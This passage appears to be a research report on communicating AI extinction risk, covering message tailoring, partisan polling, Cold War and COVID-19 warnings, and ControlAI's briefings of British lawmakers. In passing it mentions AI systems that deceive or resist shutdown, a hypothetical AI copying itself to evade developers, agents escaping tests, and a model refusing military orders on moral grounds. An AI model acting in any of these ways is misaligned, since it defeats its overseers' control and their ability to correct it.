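The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.39 points to 0.31, mostly because liberals were less supportive after reading the purity text. Support rose slightly among conservatives, but the analysis included only 54 of them, so the rise could easily be chance.

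Castelo and Ward then recruited 200 conservatives and strengthened the conservative text with appeals to tradition and patriotism. Average support was 6.23 among those who read it and 6.26 among those who read a text about fairness and care. With about 94 people in each group after exclusions, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Castelo and Ward suggest the message might have worked better from a trusted conservative source.

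Reframing also did poorly in a much larger test of climate messages. Michael Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed responses by political ideology in the same international project that tested the "doom and gloom" text, using data from 51,224 people in 60 countries. Three of the eleven interventions raised both climate belief and policy support across the political spectrum, but a text that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity was not among them.

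### When does tailoring pay?

Tailoring is useful only if different groups respond best to different messages. Its advantage can be written as:

gain from tailoring = average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose half the audience is liberal and half conservative. A fairness message raises support for safety tests by 5 points among liberals and 3 among conservatives, while a security message raises it by 3 points among liberals and 5 among conservatives. Tailoring the message to each group raises support by 5 points on average, compared with 4 for either message alone. Now suppose the fairness message raises support by 5 points among liberals and 4 among conservatives, and the security message raises it by 3 in both groups. Liberals still respond more strongly to the fairness message than conservatives do, but it is the better message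 for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing.

The second case may be more common. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed many survey experiments and found that people on opposite sides of an issue usually moved in the same direction by similar amounts. They still disagreed afterwards because they had started far apart. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) also ran 59 experiments on political advertisements with about 34,000 people. The effects were small on average and varied little with the advertisement or the viewer's party.

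Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for tailoring in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Microtargeting means choosing messages for people based on their personal characteristics. They tested policy advertisements on one sample, used machine learning to predict which would work best for whom, and tried the predictions on new people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, their method was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they studied, and using more than one personal characteristic brought no further gain. A campaign might learn something from testing its messages separately on Republicans and Democrats, but probably wouldn't need to divide its audience more finely.

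AI-written messages don't seem to have changed this. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages to 8,587 people. Messages that used the reader's personal details were no more persuasive overall than messages that didn't.

Few experiments compare how Republicans and Democrats respond to warnings of AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, but that was only a MaxDiff ranking. In Engagious' focus groups, one script convinced both conservatives and liberals. Subgroup comparisons also need large samples, because detecting a difference in a message's effect between two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole audience.

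### Conservatives, Republicans and AI

Castelo and Ward found in 2021 that conservatives were more wary of AI. In a survey of 400 Americans, socially conservative people thought medical AI and driverless cars were riskier and felt less comfortable relying on them. In another, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted AI less with tasks that had serious consequences, such as diagnosing disease, but not with tasks like recommending music. These relationships were weak. Castelo and Ward attributed them to conservatives' greater sensitivity to risk, but acknowledged that conservatives might instead have disliked the companies that made AI, which critics often accused of hostility to conservative views.

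Party opinion has since changed too quickly for sensitivity to risk alone to explain it. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in June 2025. The share among Republicans fell 9 points after 2023, to 50%. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

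The parties also switched places on trust in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, so anyone who tells Democrats that "government should regulate AI" is now asking them to trust an administration they oppose. A message tailored to the parties' views in 2024 could have been out of date within two years.

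Several polls from 2026 show how the parties compare on fear and on policy. Laidlaw's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down *Politico*'s results by 2024 vote. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives AP-NORC's September results, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* covers the AI Policy Institute's poll of likely voters. The other two rows come from ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers.

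| View | Republicans or the right | Democrats or the left | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 | Laidlaw |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will | 61% | 72% | 11 | Laidlaw |
| AI development should pause | 44% | 58% | 14 | Laidlaw |
| AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 22 | Labow |
| Government has done too little about AI | 53% | 77% | 24 | ScienceBlog |
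| Oppose data centres in their community | 52% | 76% | 24 | Talking Points Memo |
| AI needs regulatory guardrails | 77% | 82% | 5 | Tech.co |

The parties seem to differ somewhat more on policy than on fear, but *Politico*'s 14-point gap on a pause is too close to its 11-point gap on risk to be sure. The difference is clearer when people choose between a pause and continued development. The left preferred a pause by 30 points, while the right was almost evenly split (44% to 40%). The gap on guardrails is small, which suggests that the parties divide most when President Trump has taken a side on the issue or when people are judging his government's record. This is only a plausible reading, because the polls used different wordings and samples.

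A message about national security could also backfire with Republicans by sounding like a reason to win the AI race, as a comparison with nuclear weapons might. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with China highly important.

### How climate change became partisan

Climate change wasn't always a partisan issue in the United States. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1997 Gallup found that roughly half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

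Much of the research attributes this split to elite cues, meaning signals from politicians and other prominent people about what their side believes. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys of public concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010. They found that political elites and advocacy groups had a large influence on concern, publicising scientific information had a minor one, and extreme weather had none. These findings are correlations over time, so politicians may also have been following their voters.

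Experiments provide better evidence that cues can cause a split. Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman (2018) showed Americans climate policies and varied which party's legislators backed them. Both Democrats and Republicans supported the same policy more when their own party backed it. Party labels can widen disagreement between the parties, whereas arguments usually shift both parties' views in the same direction.

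Cues from the opposing party can also influence people's views. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that, as climate change became a political issue, news coverage contained more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican sceptics. They argue that many Republicans became sceptical partly in reaction to Democrats. If so, a campaign can polarise an issue just by making one party its most visible supporter.

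### Keeping AI from going the same way

Democrats have a strong incentive to champion AI regulation. *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes a poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states. In it, 91% wanted the party's next presidential candidate to have a plan for AI, and 83% wanted the candidate to refuse money from AI companies. A group that supports AI regulation hosted the event where the results were presented.

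Data centres have started to divide the parties. Many Democrats campaigned against them in the 2026 midterms. Trump supported them, but many Republican candidates kept their distance from his position. According to Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party and ideology. Campaigners who link AI catastrophe to data centres gain a popular local cause but may also make the catastrophe sound like a Democratic issue.

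Other cues still cross party lines. In September 2026 the progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined the same forum on AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet, either. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

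Campaigners who want to keep the issue nonpartisan should recruit supporters from both parties before a proposal becomes known as one party's bill. They also have reason to be careful with segments such as the World Guardians, who may be the quickest to sign a petition. A movement made up mostly of affluent progressives would give conservatives an easy cue to oppose it.

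## What do the Cold War and COVID-19 teach about warning the public?

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so nobody can study how the public responded to warnings before one. But scientists, officials and campaigners have warned people about nuclear war since 1945, and about a pandemic in 2020, and researchers measured some of the effects of the warnings in both cases.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

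After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, many of the scientists who had helped build the bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy. They also opposed the US May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have given military officers a share in controlling atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. The American Physical Society calls their publicity campaign against the bill unprecedented.

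The scientists who campaigned for international control of atomic energy relied mainly on fear, according to the historian Paul Boyer. They reasoned that if they made atomic destruction vivid enough, Americans would demand that their leaders remove the danger. In a 1946 article, the physicist Edward Condon described cities in which any room or filing cabinet might hide an atomic bomb. In *Fallout* (1998), Boyer credits the campaign with little beyond the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy at home. The effort to establish international control failed. When President Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, most of the public supported him.

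Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and had taken part in the campaign, concluded in 1951 that it had left Americans "half-educated". They had learned how terrible the bomb was, but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it, so many wanted more bombs than the enemy had. During the debate over the hydrogen bomb, a critic quoted in *Time* doubted that sensational descriptions of atomic war would frighten Russia's rulers and thought the descriptions mainly confused people.

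Boyer goes further and traces the arms race partly to the terror the scientists had encouraged. This is hard to establish, because Americans would have been alarmed anyway when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control and tested its own bomb in 1949. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) puts more of the blame on the scientists' disagreements and their failure to back the campaign fully. Rabinowitch's complaint is narrower and more useful to anyone warning about AI, because a frightened audience that doesn't understand the proposed remedy may choose a different one.

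### Civil defence and fallout

The American government wanted people calm enough to prepare for a nuclear attack. Its 1951 film *Duck and Cover* starred a cartoon turtle and taught schoolchildren to drop down and cover their heads. The advice made sense for anyone far enough from an explosion to survive the blast but close enough for windows to shatter, though it would not protect people near a hydrogen bomb. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, one teacher told her pupils to get under their desks, and they escaped the flying glass.

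Some officials were much more reassuring than the film. One government handbook told readers not to believe "foolish stories" about radiation causing cancer. The army's deputy surgeon general said everything a doctor needed to know about radiation disease would fit on one sheet of paper.

The reassurance didn't last. The share of Americans who rated their own chances in a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983, though by then the weapons had become far more destructive. Drills meant to calm children seem to have frightened many of them. When Boyer asked audiences about their nuclear memories, they often recalled sirens and crouching under school desks.

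From 1954, scientists warned that nuclear tests were spreading radioactive material around the world, while officials played down the danger. Boyer thinks the public's alarm was crucial in bringing about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 probably mattered too, because it gave both superpowers a reason to reduce tension.

This warning had advantages over the earlier campaign. The harm was already happening, and researchers could measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance, in milk and in children's teeth. Campaigners also had a specific demand that a single treaty could meet. But success had a drawback for those who wanted disarmament, because testing continued underground, where it no longer contaminated milk, and public interest in nuclear weapons declined.

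### A bomb on your own city

In 1962 a group of Boston doctors described in *The New England Journal of Medicine* what a nuclear attack would do to their city. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, made this approach famous after reviving the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978. In her speeches she described what a bomb would do to the place where she was speaking, which activists called a "bombing run".

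Many of them said the speech had brought them into the movement, but nobody appears to have tested its effect in an experiment, and people who were unmoved by it were less likely to tell their stories. In 1984 the group's executive director, Jane Wales, said the time for such speeches had passed. An audience member had interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

Some campaigners attributed inaction to psychic numbing, a term from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and found that many had stopped feeling anything to keep functioning among the dead. He later argued that people living under the threat of nuclear war also shut off their feelings about it. If he was right, a more vivid warning could numb them further.

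Paul Slovic uses the same term differently, to mean that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named hungry girl, but $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. A warning that AI could kill eight billion people may therefore stir no more feeling than a warning about a much smaller disaster.

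The psychologist Susan Fiske doubted that most people were suppressing terror. Her paper *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of Americans. In Pittsburgh, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Yet they seldom worried about it and hardly ever acted. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who had a one-third chance of dying, believed she couldn't change her odds, and got on with her life. If people are right that protest wouldn't help, their inaction is reasonable and can be explained without hidden terror.

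Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in believing that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could live through one.

*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports a 1981 *Newsweek* poll in which 47% of Americans said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds. This is some evidence of deliberate avoidance, but people who know they are avoiding a subject are not numb in Lifton's sense. Powell also cites a study of American high-school students by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, which separated worry about nuclear war from despair, the belief that annihilation was likely and humanity probably wouldn't survive. Worried students tended to be more interested in politics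 and more willing to take part in it, while despairing students tended to be less so. Worry and despair were uncorrelated, so polling people only on how likely they think AI extinction is could miss the difference.

### Nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade*, a Sunday magazine that reached about 80 million people, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze the Earth. In his main scenario, temperatures on land would fall to −25°C. Sagan and four colleagues had discussed their results with other scientists that April, but their paper did not appear in *Science* until December. In the meantime they hired a public relations firm and held a conference with a satellite link to Soviet scientists.

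A box in the *Parade* article, headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO", suggested writing to the American and Soviet leaders. Powell points out how small this action was compared with the danger. The suggestion also reminded readers that two other people would make the decision.

Other scientists soon disputed the forecast. Sagan's team had used a simple model that left out the oceans' warming effect and the seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. They wrote that the worst global conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", though they still expected serious damage to food supplies. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and again found severe cooling that would last for years.

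Sagan's urgency was understandable, since a war could have started before scientists finished arguing. But announcing one team's result so confidently made later disagreement look as if scientists were backing down. He lost more credibility in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke didn't rise high enough to do that, and critics used the failed forecast to argue against nuclear winter.

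### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, and 62% of households watching television at the time had it on (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). Antinuclear groups hoped it would win people over, while conservatives called it propaganda.

Fiske examined the many studies of the film's effects. People thought more about nuclear war for several weeks and became more pessimistic about food, medical care and survival after such a war. But the studies repeatedly found no change in their views on arms control or defence spending. The film proposed no policy, and 77% of Americans already wanted both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals, which left little room for support to grow. People didn't flood the White House or Congress with letters,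 but some contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after The Day After*, surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. The short interval left little time for other news to affect the answers, but the surveys could measure only immediate effects. The researchers found no new antinuclear movement but did find a surprising "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan. ABC's interview with his secretary of state, George Shultz, straight after the film may have contributed.

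In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found larger effects by asking about feelings and intentions as well as policies. They surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war but were more likely to say they intended to do something about it. By contrast, Fiske had concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred among people who hadn't watched, so publicity around the film or other news could have caused them.

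Powell collected polls from the same months that help to put the film and nuclear winter in proportion.

| Poll in 1983 | Event since the previous poll | Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| June | (first poll) | 51% |
| September | Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner | 59% |
| December | *Parade* article and *The Day After* | 60% |

These polls can't prove what caused each change, but worry rose by eight points after a real incident and by one point after two enormous media events. In December, 18% of respondents named nuclear war or arms control as the country's main problem, while 52% named the economy.

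### What changed policy?

The most important viewer of *The Day After* may have been Reagan, who saw it about a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate an entire class of missiles.

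Reagan's diary doesn't show a reversal. In the passage quoted by Mental Floss, he concluded that the United States had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war. He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Powell repeats a popular story that Reagan later sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the negotiations, but Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth. The film may have reinforced a fear that Reagan already had. Gorbachev's reforms, and evidence that Soviet officials had feared an American attack in 1983, explain what followed at least as well.

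Warnings about nuclear winter may also have influenced leaders more than the public. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. But the American defence department told Congress in 1985 that it strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield.

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, while the campaign for a nuclear freeze was growing, and Boyer says the announcement undercut the campaign. Frightened people wanted protection, and Reagan offered them missile defense instead of a freeze. Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb had met a similar demand in 1950. Fear of AI could likewise increase support for a government race to build it first.

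### COVID-19: early reassurance and masks

In January 2020 President Trump said the United States had the new coronavirus "totally under control". On 29 February Jerome Adams, the surgeon general, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public but that health workers needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people to wear cloth face coverings in public.

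Officials had good reasons for the reversal. Evidence had grown that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and cloth coverings didn't use up hospital supplies. But the earlier advice was partly a decision to ration masks, and officials had presented it as a scientific finding that masks didn't work. When the advice changed, people could reasonably wonder whether officials had misled them.

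Pew found in January 2022 that 60% of Americans had felt confused by changing advice on how to slow the spread of the virus, up from 53% the previous summer. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Neither figure shows how much damage the mask reversal did. Confidence fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats, so political conflict over the pandemic probably explains much of the decline.

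In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with over 6,000 Americans to test the effect of false certainty. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 forecasts could raise support for policies based on them in the short term. If the forecasts then changed, the gain could shrink, and trust in science could fall. But in some of the experiments, emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust.

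### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Officials also had to explain why a few hundred cases justified closing schools. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying, often by treating it as if it grew by the same amount each day. Suppose a country has 974 infections, and the total grows by 26% a day. Someone who adds the first day's increase 30 times would expect about 8,600 infections after a month. The correct calculation is:

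974 × 1.26³⁰ ≈ 1 million

If the country slowed growth from 26% to 9% a day, the total would be only about 13,000. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele used a scenario like this in a 2020 experiment, and most participants drastically underestimated how many infections such measures would prevent. Participants did better when the growth was described as doubling every three days rather than as 26% a day. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked how much time the measures would gain rather than how many infections they would prevent.

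In experiments with Americans in March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that instructions to help people avoid underestimating the virus's growth also increased their support for social distancing. Those participants were living through an outbreak and could start distancing that day.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame some of the disbelief in AI scenarios on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. They cite evidence that this bias affects even highly educated people who know about it. If the length of task an AI system could complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two, which few people would guess. "Doubles every four months" is therefore probably clearer than "grows by 19% a month".

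Explaining exponential growth won't settle the dispute about AI, though, because many sceptics already understand it but expect the trend to slow. Epidemics slow too, as the virus runs out of people to infect or people change their behaviour. A communicator who explains the doubling should also explain what could end it.

### Openness about drawbacks

In July 2021 President Biden told a television audience, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." Nine days later the CDC described an outbreak in Massachusetts in which about three-quarters of the 469 infected residents were fully vaccinated. The vaccines still greatly reduced the risk of severe illness, but Biden had promised that they would prevent infection altogether.

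In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) compared vague, reassuring information about a vaccine with specific information about its good or bad features. Openness about its bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

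Communicators therefore can't assume honesty will help in the short term. A health authority that describes a vaccine's serious drawback may lose some vaccinations now, but it keeps trust it will need for the next vaccine or outbreak. A campaigner deciding whether to admit that many experts think AI extinction is unlikely faces a similar choice. The comparison is inexact because people in Petersen's study were judging a health authority, whereas many people already distrust those who warn about AI.

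### How to give advice that may change

The CDC and the World Health Organization advise communicators in a crisis to speak early, be open about what nobody knows yet, and give people something useful to do. The first explanation people hear affects how they interpret later ones. But speaking early also increases the chance of being wrong, so communicators should say in advance what would change their advice.

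An official following these principles in February 2020 could have said: "Please leave medical masks for hospitals, which are running short. We don't yet know whether people without symptoms often spread this virus. If we learn that they do, we'll probably ask everyone to cover their faces." The change in April would then have looked like part of the plan. No experiment seems to have tested this exact wording, but Kreps and Kriner's results on reversals are a reason to try it.

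Someone warning about AI could say: "I don't think today's systems could wipe us out. I'd be more worried if one could copy itself to other computers and keep running after its developers tried to stop it. I'd be less worried if researchers could reliably check what goals a system has learned." This gives listeners a way to judge future news and makes it harder for the speaker to treat every event as proof of the warning.

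### Can these lessons apply to AI?

Trippenbach and colleagues defend their advice against talking about extinction by pointing out that people have experienced nothing like a takeover by AI. They accept that *The Day After* affected opinion and policy, but argue that it could do so because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

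Their point about experience is plausible, but *The Day After* is a weak example. The film hardly changed views on policy even among people who knew about Hiroshima, so a lack of precedent can't be the only reason warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. Fiske also found that most people pictured nuclear war abstractly, as total ruin with little human detail, despite the photographs.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War. They argue that humanity has avoided nuclear war partly because leaders on both sides understood that they would lose everything themselves. But those leaders knew what the weapons would do, because two bombs had destroyed two cities. Today's leaders disagree about whether advanced AI would escape control, and a leader who expects to control it may see more to gain than to lose from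 building it.

In a 2020 essay, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used COVID-19 to question some researchers' hope that if AI improved gradually, smaller failures would teach governments to prevent larger ones. She pointed out that governments had already experienced SARS, a related disease, and could see infections rising in other countries, yet many still responded late. Most of them then closed schools and businesses within weeks, and scientists developed vaccines within a year. These responses came after people had started dying in large numbers, but there was still time to save most of the population. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, they might not be able to recover from a late response.

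People could also correct mistaken advice quickly during the pandemic, because hospitals filled up or emptied within weeks. Someone who predicts an AI catastrophe may wait years without learning whether the warning was wrong or whether precautions worked. The fallout campaign is a more practical model for AI than *The Day After*, because campaigners began with a harm that people could measure and asked for a ban that governments could check. People can similarly measure how often AI agents break out of tests, and campaigners could ask for a law requiring companies to report every case.

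## What works in briefing policymakers and security officials?

A law requiring companies to report every escape by an AI agent would need legislators to write it and officials to enforce it. These people have little time for any one subject, and their staff decide which visitors they see. They have powers and duties, so they want to know what they could do about a danger. Unlike a survey respondent, a politician who publicly backs a strange-sounding claim has to defend it to colleagues, journalists and voters.

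Many policymakers already have worries about AI other than catastrophe. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 that turned to existential fears. One Democrat was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. One Republican asked about AI-made pornography of real people, and another feared that a model might block lethal military action on moral grounds. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that voters expected lawmakers, not companies, to protect them, SecurityWeek reported.

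### Briefings in Britain

The most detailed first-hand account is by Leticia García Martínez, who briefs legislators for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers meetings from late 2024 to May 2025 with members of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none. One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported the campaign.

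Her update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person. By then, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign's statement. Staff and MPs who saw it early on had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

They were wrong, but the statement calls for less than that word suggests. Its first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems, without mentioning a ban.

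García Martínez starts with the 2023 statement on AI risk and hands over the list of signatories. She thinks that if she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", she would have to prove the claim on her own authority. Appeals to experts have had mixed results with the public, but they may be more useful to politicians, who can point to the names when someone challenges them.

She then explains that AI is "grown, not built". Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. She also points out that makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe before people use them, though this comparison can lead the conversation off topic. She keeps the arguments simple because supporters will have to repeat them in their own words.

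Some objections came from everyday experience. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. When someone says a vague "that won't happen", García Martínez advises asking why, because the assumption behind it may otherwise go unmentioned. Another parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and she now names a next step early in the meeting. She noticed little difference between the parties, and found that a lawmaker's background in computing or experience with similar problems mattered more.

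### What the signatures show

These are a campaigner's own reports, with no comparison group. García Martínez knows that politicians are polite, so she counts signatures and introductions to colleagues rather than compliments. But she doesn't say how many lawmakers ignored or declined her invitations, and those who accepted may have been unusually open to the subject. She also credits other causes, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. After the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began recruiting one another.

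lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so perhaps a third of the signatories signed by email or before their meeting began.

The same post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The monthly rates in this table are simple divisions of its figures.

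| Campaign | Who signed | Time | Signatures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge, referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI's recruitment was at or near the top of the group. It was certainly fast for a subject that was new to most lawmakers, with about three people working on it. But 32 of the 125 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Without them the rate is 5.8 a month, which is slower than the People's Pledge. The commitments also differed, since MPs backed the Big Ask by adding their names to a parliamentary motion, which costs little. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and discloses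 this.

ControlAI could cheaply get better evidence on whether its briefings work by choosing at random which half of a list of lawmakers to invite first, then comparing how often each half raised AI risk in Parliament over the next six months.

Besides signing, supporters have pushed for legislation. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister to back it. The government said it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills introduced by individual members without government support rarely become law.

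The refusal shows the limits of briefing ordinary legislators when ministers control most of what Parliament passes. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 meetings on AI with the AI industry or its supporters, by lgonza's count, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" in the United States since mid-2025. Most were probably staff. By lgonza's count, the group met 18 members in about nine months, along with staff at more than 90 offices. García Martínez recommends trying out new arguments on staff, who ask more questions than their employers and admit more openly what they haven't understood.

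### What surveys and experiments have found

*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT came out. Support for government regulation of AI rose in both parties and became the majority view among Republicans. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the rise, and they cover the views of county and town politicians more than three years ago. No comparable survey of members of Congress appears to have come out since the summer of 2026.

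In the most relevant experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Legislators engaged more with emails that contained a story or expert information than with a general email, and stories did about as well as expert information. But clicking on a link is weak evidence that a legislator would support a law.

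Legislators and their staff may prefer different kinds of briefs. Ross Brownson and colleagues (2011) gave each of 291 state-level policymakers one of several briefs on breast cancer screening. Legislators found a brief with data on their own state most useful, while staff preferred one that combined state data with a personal story.

Campaigners often show politicians polls, which can influence how they vote. In a 2008 experiment, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a proposal before the state's legislature, then gave the local results to half of its 70 House members, chosen at random. Those members were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 state legislators an online summary of local opinion on several issues, but only 11% opened it, and those who did judged their constituents' views no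 more accurately afterwards. The New Mexico poll may have had more influence because it concerned a vote the members were about to cast. García Martínez shows lawmakers national figures, such as the 87% of Britons who want developers to prove that AI is safe before release. Polls of a lawmaker's own constituents about a specific bill might be more persuasive.

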